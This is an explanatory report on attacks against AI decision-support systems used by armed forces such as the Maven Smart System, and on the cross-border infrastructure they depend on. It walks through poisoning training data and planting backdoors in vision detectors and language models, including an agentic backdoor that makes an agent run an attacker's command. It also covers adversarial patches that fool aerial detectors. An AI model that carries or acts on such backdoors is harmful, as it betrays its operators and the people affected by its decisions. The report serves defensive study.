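# Cyberattacks on AI-Enabled Military Decision Systems and the Cross-Border Infrastructure They Depend On

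## What is an AI-enabled military decision system, and what does it run on?

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses artificial intelligence to turn large amounts of data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. Armed forces use these systems to find and rank targets, track supplies and draft plans. An adversary can undermine those decisions by tampering with the data or the AI models, or by deceiving the people who use the system. The adversary can also attack the commercial clouds, satellites, cables and suppliers the software needs to run. Much of that infrastructure also serves civilians, and a good deal of it is in other countries.

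*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision support to the 1970s, when developers wrote the rules by hand as large decision trees. Machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from examples, has since taken over much of that work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) separates systems that only improve a commander's picture of the battlefield from systems that also propose what to do. TITAN, a truck-mounted station that gathers and displays sensor data, is in the first group, while Thunderforge, a US planning prototype that uses language models to draft operations plans, is in the second. Someone who tampers with Thunderforge changes the options a commander chooses between as well as the picture of the battlefield.

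Unlike an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human input at the time, an AI-DSS does not fire anything. The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that it does not cover software that nominates targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to a presumption that such software leaves human judgment intact because a person still authorises the strike. They think the presumption is flawed because the system has shaped the choice before the person makes it.

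### The Maven Smart System

Most public information about fielded systems concerns one American product, the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Google, an early partner, worked on tools to help analysts review huge volumes of video. It withdrew in 2018 under pressure from its employees, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026).

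Maven has grown quickly since then. A 2024 contract opened it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the US military's regional and functional headquarters (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). According to Pentagon figures, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October, the Marine Corps made accounts available at every level of the commands on its list. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) puts the ceiling of Palantir's contract at nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

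Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told reporters that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). This consolidation is convenient for users, but it gives an attacker one target in place of several, because a fault in Maven now affects work that separate programs used to do.

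The heaviest use so far came in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports a claim by Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Sankar is describing his own company's product, but if his figures are accurate, that person has about 14 seconds per strike. At that pace, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough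 checking, becomes a worry.

Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, was one component of Maven when the war began. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes the military using it to speed up target analysis, produce other intelligence and simulate battlefield scenarios. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on earlier reports, attributes roughly 1,000 target suggestions on the first day to Claude working inside Maven. Sankar denies that AI picks the targets. The public record does not show how many suggestions came from Claude and how many from Maven's older image-recognition tools.

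Maven has since stopped using Claude. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons; the Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply chain risk. An appeals court sided with the Pentagon in September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). That month, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Maven's users were by then working with OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Sankar adds Google's models and Nvidia's Nemotron to the list. Michael also conceded that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. The episode involved no attack, but it showed how quickly a military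 may have to replace a component it does not own.

Other states field related systems, though the evidence about them is much thinner. Israel's Lavender scores individual people as possible targets using phone metadata, social media connections and changes of address, while its Gospel evaluates buildings, tunnels and other structures. Outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, as Wood and colleagues note. Ukraine runs its own digital battle map, Delta, and the American company Clearview AI has offered it facial recognition. NATO bought a version of Maven from Palantir in 2025. According to Drinkall, China has made AI in military planning a national priority. Neither China nor Russia has published contract records comparable to the American ones, so claims about how their systems would behave under attack are mostly inference.

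### From a satellite image to a commander's approval

Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry parked beside a warehouse. The satellite may belong to the US government or to a company such as Planet Labs, which sells images to many customers. Besides satellite images, Maven draws on data brokers, social media and the military's own drones and sensors, according to the Brennan Center.

The image travels by radio from the satellite to a ground station, then over fibre-optic cable to a data centre. Satellite operators and telecommunications carriers own much of this link, and the ground station must be under the satellite's path, which may put it in another country.

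The image is then stored at the data centre. The Marine Corps describes Maven as a government-owned commercial platform that a contractor operates and that holds Defense Department data. The department therefore owns the picture of the lorry, while a company runs the software that handles it. A third party can own the computers on which the software runs. For example, Drinkall's list of US contracts includes Claude running in a classified cloud supplied through Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), and an OpenAI model cleared for a Microsoft cloud.

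A detection model then scans the image. It draws a box around the lorry, adds a label such as "military truck" and gives the match a confidence score. Stanley has said that the Pentagon itself develops some of Maven's algorithms; contractors have supplied others. In Pentagon data from 2024, which Air Force Times cites from a Bloomberg report, Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are two years old and a poor guide to the current models, but they show that a detection could not be taken as fact.

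Data fusion is meant to make up for this. Palantir's software combines the label with whatever else the military holds on the same place and time. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, this includes intercepted calls between enemy commanders and social media posts from civilians who have noticed unusual military movement. Three weak signals that agree make a stronger case than any one of them, provided they are independent.

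The result appears on an analyst's screen as an entry in a ranked list, with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. The analyst selects the lorry and asks for strike options, and the software pairs available aircraft or missiles with suitable munitions. If new intelligence shows the lorry is about to leave, the analyst can ask for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. These may involve a bigger blast and a higher estimate of civilian harm. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping within one program, which takes minutes instead of the hours or days it once did. Palantir supplies the interface, but any language model used to draft the summary belongs to that model's vendor.

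The last step is approval. A commander, advised by a military lawyer, weighs the chance that the target escapes against the harm the strike would do, then approves or rejects the strike. Only the armed force carries out this step. But the commander usually judges the entry on the list rather than the original photograph, so an error from any earlier step is presented to the commander as a finding.

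### Training, inference and weights

Each model in this chain is a mathematical function, *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), where *x* is the input (the satellite image), *y* is the output (the label and its score), and *w* is the weights, a long list of numbers that determines how the function turns *x* into *y*. A large language model has billions of weights.

Training is how developers find good values for them. They run an example with a known answer through the model and measure how far the output is from that answer, a quantity called the loss, *L*. Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss:

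*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

The symbol η is a small step size, and the fraction is how much the loss changes when a weight changes. Developers repeat this update over a very large number of examples. During inference, when the finished model is in use, the weights stay fixed and the model assigns a label to each new image. An attacker can therefore cause a wrong label *y* by changing the weights *w*, through the training data or the stored file, or by changing the input *x*. Developers never write an explicit rule for what a lorry looks like, so there is no such rule in the file that someone could check for changes.

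AI thus depends on data, algorithms and computing power, and each can be a bottleneck for an armed force. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that data about war is scarce and that enemy deception skews it. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. At cinema speed, that is a little over nine hours of film. For language models, the algorithms (the design of the function and the method for training it) come largely from commercial laboratories. Computing power comes from specialised chips in data centres, and secrecy makes it scarcer. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. It is asking Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme of government-owned, contractor-operated centres.

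### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

An integrity attack makes a system produce wrong outputs. For example, an adversary might feed false sensor data into an AI-DSS so that it identifies the lorry as a missile launcher. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this kind of manipulation among failures researchers have observed in experiments with frontier AI models, and infer that military systems could fail in the same way.

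Wrong data can kill people even when no adversary is involved. On the first day of the Iran campaign, a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. US officials told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. Semafor's sources blame people working from outdated information, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst's note was missed and that computer systems did not exchange data. *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites the use of Maven along with old data and imagery. The accounts differ on how much blame the software deserves, but in all of them an outdated record passed through the whole chain without anyone stopping it, and a record falsified by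 an enemy would take the same path.

An availability attack makes a system unusable. In 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The strikes were physical, but jamming a link or locking administrators out of a cloud has the same kind of effect. The strikes show that such data centres are targets, but Gupta names no military system that stopped working as a result, so it remains unclear what an AI-DSS would lose if they were hit.

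A confidentiality attack reveals a system's secrets, such as target lists, sources, or the model's weights, which a thief can copy as a file. The closest military example is a security weakness rather than a known theft. In 2025 the US Army warned that a battlefield communications system from Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril was a "black box" in which the Army could not tell whether unauthorised users had access to applications and data. The Brennan Center reports that the Army has apparently mitigated the problem, but asks whether other systems have similar flaws.

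### Where the chain leaves military and national control

Maven runs on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks. Outsiders cannot simply log in to the classified ones, but Maven's inputs and components come from outside them. Commercial images are taken by a company's satellite and cross that company's network before they reach the military. Language models are trained in a vendor's data centre, and the Pentagon then brings the finished weights onto its own networks. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. Any flaw or tampering introduced at a vendor before delivery would enter those networks with the product.

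Some governments have much more control over such a supplier than others. Planet Labs agreed to a White House request to withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, with case-by-case exceptions. Ukraine had no comparable influence over SpaceX in 2022. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, decided not to activate its Starlink satellite internet service around Crimea, and Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships there lost their connection and washed ashore.

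The chain crosses national borders at the ground stations, cables, overseas data centres and chip factories. Gupta treats the United States as the owner of its own technology, which slightly overstates its independence, since its most advanced AI chips still come largely from Taiwan. Smaller powers rely on other countries for far more of their technology. By Gupta's figures, 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers. Building data centres at home only partly reduces this dependence, because a US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American authorities compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world. A US court order could therefore reach a defence ministry's records in a data centre in its own capital if an American company runs the building.

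## How can an adversary corrupt what a system learns?

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Attackers do this before the system goes into service, sometimes years before, so the model is deployed with corrupted weights. False documents that a language model reads while answering are a separate problem, because they don't change its weights. Almost everything known about poisoning comes from laboratories and civilian systems. How much it matters to an armed force depends first on whether an adversary can reach the training data.

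### Ways into the training set

Data that anyone can publish is the easiest to poison. Developers of large models automatically collect more text and images from the public web than any staff could review. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes attackers who edit Wikipedia just before a periodic snapshot of the site is taken. Editors may soon correct the live page, but the false text stays in the snapshot, and models trained on the snapshot learn from it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate that such an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training dataset.

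Image models also need people to draw boxes around objects and name them, and many developers hire crowd workers for this. A hostile worker can mislabel a few chosen pictures among many correct ones. Hershkovitz thinks 3–5% of workers acting together could shift a model's behaviour. He infers this partly from research on how many crowd workers give careless or insincere answers, but that research is weak evidence about sabotage. An insider with direct access to the dataset could do the same more precisely.

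Battlefield footage is harder to tamper with, but the enemy can influence what it shows. Suppose an army trains a detector on drone film of enemy lorries, some of it its own and some captured or received from allies. The enemy could corrupt that data by putting the same marking on every lorry of one type. The labels would still be correct, and the enemy would not have to break into any system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a civilian equivalent, in which malware writers submit their own files to the services that collect samples for antivirus models, and the defenders then label the files themselves. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and considers it a realistic threat. The lorry example is an inference from NIST's case.

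Routine retraining gives an attacker more chances to corrupt a model. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, assumes that operators will periodically fine-tune a model (train it further) on data from its own use. NIST gives the example of software that monitors industrial plants for cyberattacks. Operators retrain it because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor during retraining can train the software to treat such readings as normal, so it will ignore the real attack.

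### What the model learns, and why tests miss it

When an attacker has poisoned some of the examples, the total loss that training reduces has two parts:

*L*(total) = Σ(clean) *L*(*f*(*x*, *w*), *y*) + Σ(poisoned) *L*(*f*(*x*′, *w*), *y*′)

Here *x*′ is an image the attacker has chosen or altered, and *y*′ is the label that comes with it. Training treats both sums in the same way because nothing marks the examples in the second as hostile. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that large networks can memorise odd examples without getting much worse at normal ones. Training can therefore make both sums small at once.

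The result depends on the attacker's aim. Untargeted poisoning makes the model worse at everything, for example by swapping labels at random so that it confuses lorries, cars and tanks. This can take a great deal of bad data, and NIST notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer only for a few chosen inputs. For example, the model might misclassify one type of missile launcher as a civilian lorry but otherwise remain accurate, with no further action by the attacker. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. The attacker has to get the trigger in front of the sensor, but can choose when the model fails.

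An accuracy test uses images that the developers set aside from training. If none of them contains the trigger, the test measures only how well the model does on clean data. Suppose a detector labels 95% of ordinary images correctly and gets every image with the trigger wrong. On 10,000 clean images it scores 95%, the same as an equally accurate unpoisoned detector. If ten of those images contained the trigger, the score would drop by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If the test images come from the same poisoned source as the training images, the wrong answers even count as correct.

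### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried to plant a backdoor in models that detect military vehicles in *AutoDetect*. Large public sets of military vehicle images are scarce, so they built a small one, MilCivVeh, from pictures available online. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank.

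Liezenga and colleagues used an existing attack called BadDet, which adds a small, recognisable square patch to a share of the training images and changes the labels in those images to one class, here "military truck". If the backdoor works, the patch makes the trained detector report trucks where there are none. They fine-tuned two ready-made detectors, the older YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on the poisoned data and tried nine patch sizes. The table gives the most successful patch size for each share of poisoned images. The F1 score combines the share of a detector's reports that are correct with the share of real objects it finds.

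| Detector | Training images poisoned | Best attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | none | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 28.9% | 80.1% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 52.2% | 71.5% |
| YOLOv10 | none | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 39.4% | 79.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 49.5% | 69.1% |

These are best cases. With 30% of the data poisoned, eight of the nine YOLOv10 runs had success rates between 17% and 24%. BadDet reported higher rates on civilian photographs, 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard datasets, with the same share of the data poisoned.

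This result would serve an attacker poorly, because anyone who tested the detector would notice its score falling from 95% to 70%. The detectors also mistook objects in clean images for trucks, often at a rate similar to or higher than that in patched images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels probably caused most of the damage and the patch caused little. The attack was meant to plant a backdoor, but its effect seems closer to that of untargeted poisoning.

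Many published attacks depend on adding faint noise to an image at the moment of use. Liezenga and colleagues think this is unrealistic against a military, which guards its cameras and data closely. They also expect pre-deployment testing to expose any attack that makes a detector fail on a whole class of objects without a trigger. They chose BadDet because its trigger can be a printed patch on a tank or a building, which needs no access to the network. That seems right about the trigger, but the team added its patches digitally in both training and testing. The experiment therefore leaves out the step that makes the attack realistic, in which a camera photographs a real patch from far away or in bad light.

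### Screening the images before training

The team's defence, AutoDetect, checks images before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but makes larger errors on strange patches. AutoDetect measures the error in every small square of an image and flags the image if the largest error is above a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of errors in a sample of clean images.

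Liezenga and colleagues scored AutoDetect by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random poisoned image as more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian datasets. PAD, an earlier patch finder, scored 0.902 on MilCivVeh but only 0.633 and 0.725 on the civilian datasets. Three of the four methods the team borrowed from factory inspection were about as good as guessing.

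AutoDetect is weak against the smallest patches, and this matters more than the paper suggests. At its standard setting, its score on one of the civilian datasets fell to almost 0.5 for the two smallest patch sizes. In the paper's attack results, one of those two sizes had the highest success rate at 30% poison for both detectors, although Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could do much harm.

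False alarms are another difficulty. The team tested AutoDetect on equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, but a real dataset would have far fewer poisoned ones. Suppose an attacker has poisoned 100 images in a dataset of 100,000. If AutoDetect classified 95% of both kinds correctly, which is close to its accuracy on one civilian dataset, it would catch 95 of the poisoned images but also flag 4,995 clean ones.

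Liezenga and colleagues call poisoning attacks on object detectors "underdeveloped" and warn that the danger would grow if clean-label methods spread to detectors. Other researchers had already begun applying those methods. *CIS-BA* (2025) reviews earlier clean-label attacks on detectors, as well as one that used a T-shirt as a physical trigger. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that responds to a household object from different angles and distances, anywhere in the image. They report no loss of accuracy on clean images, the sign that would have exposed BadDet at TNO. This research is also civilian, but defenders should not rely on a drop in test scores to reveal poisoning.

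### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models learn from far more data than detectors do. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because the attacker would have to supply an enormous amount of data.

Souly and colleagues, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the poisoning of training data in October 2025. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. For their main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per weight. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input and to write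 normally otherwise.

With 100 documents the backdoor did not take hold. With 250 it worked in every size of model, even though the largest had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The share of poison in the 13-billion-weight model is easy to work out:

- Training text: 13 billion × 20 = 260 billion tokens
- Poisoned text: 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens
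- Share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If the attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, that would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents, whereas one person could plausibly produce 250. A larger dataset also draws on more sources, which gives an attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents. Anthropic argues that experiments that poison a fixed percentage of the data involve amounts of poison that would probably never exist in reality. Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents needed stays roughly constant because larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean text.

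The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller ready-made model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor.

Gibberish is a mild failure, though, and easy to notice. The team also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

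Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested those later stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage, pretraining, and aimed for a more serious result, an AI agent that runs a command of the attacker's choosing. The backdoor survived entirely clean post-training, and it worked more often in larger models. On standard tests, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for a clean one, so the scores did not reveal the backdoor. But the main experiments used about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At a volume close to that of the 250 documents, the largest model still ran the attacker's command some of the time, which does not show that 250 documents are enough for a dependable backdoor of this kind.

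### When clean data makes poison stronger

Extra clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made the poisoning work. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for users with a particular name. The lists contained no German. The team fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 5,000 of these lists, and the copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the name appeared, and never if it did not.

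That result relies on language models' ability to pass traits to copies of themselves through data that looks unrelated. Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a simple image classifier, so it does not depend on that ability. They put a small mark on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these and some correctly labelled higher digits, the network classified 9.8% of marked 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 unmarked, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

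The explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The trigger and the task always appear together in them, so the model cannot tell which one goes with the odd behaviour, and by default it links the behaviour to the task. The clean examples show the same task without the odd behaviour. That leaves the trigger as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, *T*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

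*T* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, *T* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives *T* = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. These results are close to the 0% and 72% in the German experiment, but the match is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula also gives a low *T* when *q* is 0, which is consistent with the failure of general instruction data to produce any German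 answers.

This weakens one obvious safeguard, which is to check a doubtful batch of images by training a model on that batch alone. If the model behaves normally, a contractor might clear the batch and mix it with the customer's own vetted pictures of the same vehicles. Those pictures could then supply the contrast that the backdoor needs. Clarke and colleagues did not show that this would happen in a real detector. They worked with two small language models and handwritten digits, and did not test pretraining. With enough poisoned data, one of their language models also learned the backdoor without any clean data.

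### Tampered models from outside

If a military installs a model that is already corrupt, an attacker doesn't need access to the military's data. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat tampering with the model itself as a separate attack, called model poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues write that military developers are adopting the civilian practice of starting from ready-made models and open datasets, because working without them is slow and sometimes impossible.

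Hershkovitz describes several ways a tampered model could reach its users. An attacker can publish it under a name very close to a trusted one, as in the PoisonGPT case, where a doctored language model passed for a legitimate one. A company that trains a model for a customer controls the whole training process and could return the model with a backdoor. An intruder could also replace a model's file on the server that hosts it.

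Fine-tuning on clean military data may not remove a backdoor. If none of the new images contains the trigger, the model's response to the trigger doesn't affect the loss, so fine-tuning doesn't directly correct it. The response may still weaken as the weights change, but NIST cites backdoors that researchers designed to survive the retraining of a model's last few layers on clean data. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted in ready-made vision models, that fine-tuning activates, so a buyer who tests such a model only on delivery could miss it.

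One corrupt base model can therefore end up in many systems. If a defence ministry fine-tunes it once to spot vehicles and again to read damage reports, both copies may inherit the backdoor. Hershkovitz says that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, but does not identify a fielded system that received a poisoned one. He also argues that an attacker could choose a trigger that appears only in wartime, such as a marking on vehicles or a type of radio interference, so that peacetime exercises would never set it off. The mechanism is sound, but his four main cases are all civilian: a Microsoft chatbot, the manipulation of Wikipedia and a public image dataset, a pro-Russian propaganda network, and a research attack on a model for drug doses.

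### Classified and curated data

Image detectors are harder to poison when an armed force trains them on its own curated data, because an outsider cannot add pictures to a classified dataset. The attacker would need an insider, a careless contractor or a way to influence what the cameras see. Staff who check the labels would probably notice an attack like BadDet, which mislabels at least a fifth of the images. Liezenga and colleagues add that it takes trial and error to find a patch size and a share of poisoned images that work, which an adversary could hardly do on a secret system.

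Curation helps much less against clean-label poisoning, because the labels are correct. NIST says that data-cleaning methods work better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, but military datasets can be small. In a set the size of MilCivVeh, 30% is only about 440 images. That number may not be enough to poison a much larger set. Souly and colleagues tested text, and BadDet also used a 30% poisoning rate on civilian datasets far bigger than MilCivVeh.

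Large language models are more exposed, because their commercial developers train them on public text before any classified data reaches them. Controlling the classified documents and recording their sources does not remove poison from that earlier stage. Secrecy also helps less, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked even though they assumed the attacker knew nothing about the training method. Their largest model had 4 billion weights, and Souly and colleagues' largest had 13 billion. Both teams poisoned the training text themselves, so their experiments cannot show how many planted documents would get past a commercial developer's filters.

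## How can an adversary deceive a system in use?

An adversary can manipulate the data a trained model receives without having tampered with its training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary alters an input, or the scene in front of a sensor, so that the model produces a wrong output even though its weights are unchanged. An adversary can also interfere with the sensor, for example by giving a drone a false position, or flood the system with data that fits none of its categories. Armies have used jamming and decoys for decades, but nearly all the evidence on evasion attacks tailored to a particular model comes from laboratories and small field trials.

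### Crossing a decision boundary

A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the border between two regions is called a decision boundary. If an input lies near the boundary, a small change can push it across and change its label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022) defines an adversarial example as an input deliberately designed to cause a mistake.

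Training keeps the examples fixed and changes the weights to reduce the loss, *L*. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the loss:

choose δ to maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ, *w*), *y*), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

Here *x* is the original image, *y* is its correct label and δ is the change. The limit ε on the change to each pixel or feature is usually set low enough that a person would not notice it.

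Suppose a simple detector uses only two features of an object, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how sharp its outline is, *x*₁, and how closely its colour matches the ground, *x*₂. It computes a score,

*s* = 4*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ − 0.5

and reports a military lorry when *s* is above zero. The decision boundary is the line where *s* = 0. A lorry with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.5 scores 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the detector reports it. Now let the attacker change each feature by at most ε = 0.1:

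- Raising both features gives 2.8 − 1.8 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the detector still reports the lorry.
- Lowering *x*₁ and raising *x*₂ gives 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the detector misses it.

Both changes are the same size. The second works because it moves each feature in the direction that lowers the score. The attacker can tell these directions from the signs of the weights, +4 and −3. For a neural network, the attacker gets them from ∂*L*/∂*x*, the rate at which the loss changes with each part of the input. The boundary is curved, so the attacker usually takes many small steps instead of one.

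Real images have far more than two features, which helps the attacker. In a detector like this one, the largest possible shift in the score is ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 in the two-feature example. With 10,000 pixels and a weight of 0.01 on each, the sum is 100, so changing every pixel by 0.01 can shift the score by 1. Tiny changes that all push the score in the same direction can therefore outweigh the rest of the image.

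### From pixels to printed patterns

To change pixels, an attacker needs access to the image after the camera has taken it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) points out that an intruder with that access could probably do something more destructive. The paper allows one realistic exception, in which one service collects the images, another processes them, and the attacker alters them in transit. Commercial satellite images sent to Maven also pass from one service to another.

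Otherwise the attacker has to change the scene, for example by fixing a printed patch to a vehicle's roof. A patch can look as strange as the attacker likes, but it covers only part of the image. The camera then records

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × *T*(δ)

where *m* is 1 in the area the patch covers and 0 elsewhere, and *T*(δ) is the patch as the camera sees it after printing, tilting, shrinking and a change of light. The attacker doesn't know *T* in advance, so the usual method is to search for a pattern that lowers the model's confidence on average, over many simulated versions of *T* and many scenes.

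The attack is much weaker when a single pattern must work for all vehicles and views. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports tests on 24 simulated aerial images. Printable patterns fitted separately to each image succeeded on all 24, while a single printable pattern for all vehicles and views succeeded on 10.

Distance removes fine detail. In their set-up each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, and detail smaller than a pixel is blurred away. From a satellite whose pixels cover 30 centimetres, a patch 1.2 metres wide would be four pixels across. A pattern that small seems unlikely to have much effect, whatever its design. Angle matters too, because a roof decal seen from the side looks like a thin strip. Printers cannot reproduce every colour,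 but this was a smaller obstacle. Restricting the decal to one printer's measured colours made it weaker against some models and stronger against others.

Bad weather affects both the detector and the attacker. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) applied simulated snow, rain, fog and lighting changes to aerial photographs of cars. With no patch in the scene, these changes lowered the detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, from 56 to 34. Patches designed for such conditions reduced the detector's confidence less than ordinary patches did, but lowered its mAP slightly more.

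A second type of sensor is a bigger problem for the attacker, because ink that confuses a camera does not affect radar. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), no one has physically demonstrated an attack on models that recognise targets in synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from radar echoes. Researchers have simulated such attacks, mostly with metal corner reflectors that send back strong echoes. Thermal cameras are less safe, since researchers have made clothing from insulating material that fools infrared detectors. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues for using independent types of sensor so that deceiving one does not disable the whole system. This helps only if the software that combines the sensor data gives enough weight to the sensor that was not deceived.

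### Patches on simulated, miniature and real vehicles

Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal mainly on rendered images. The table shows how often it worked against SegFormer-B0, a model that labels every pixel, when the camera was almost directly overhead. The test images showed only three vehicles, each in many views.

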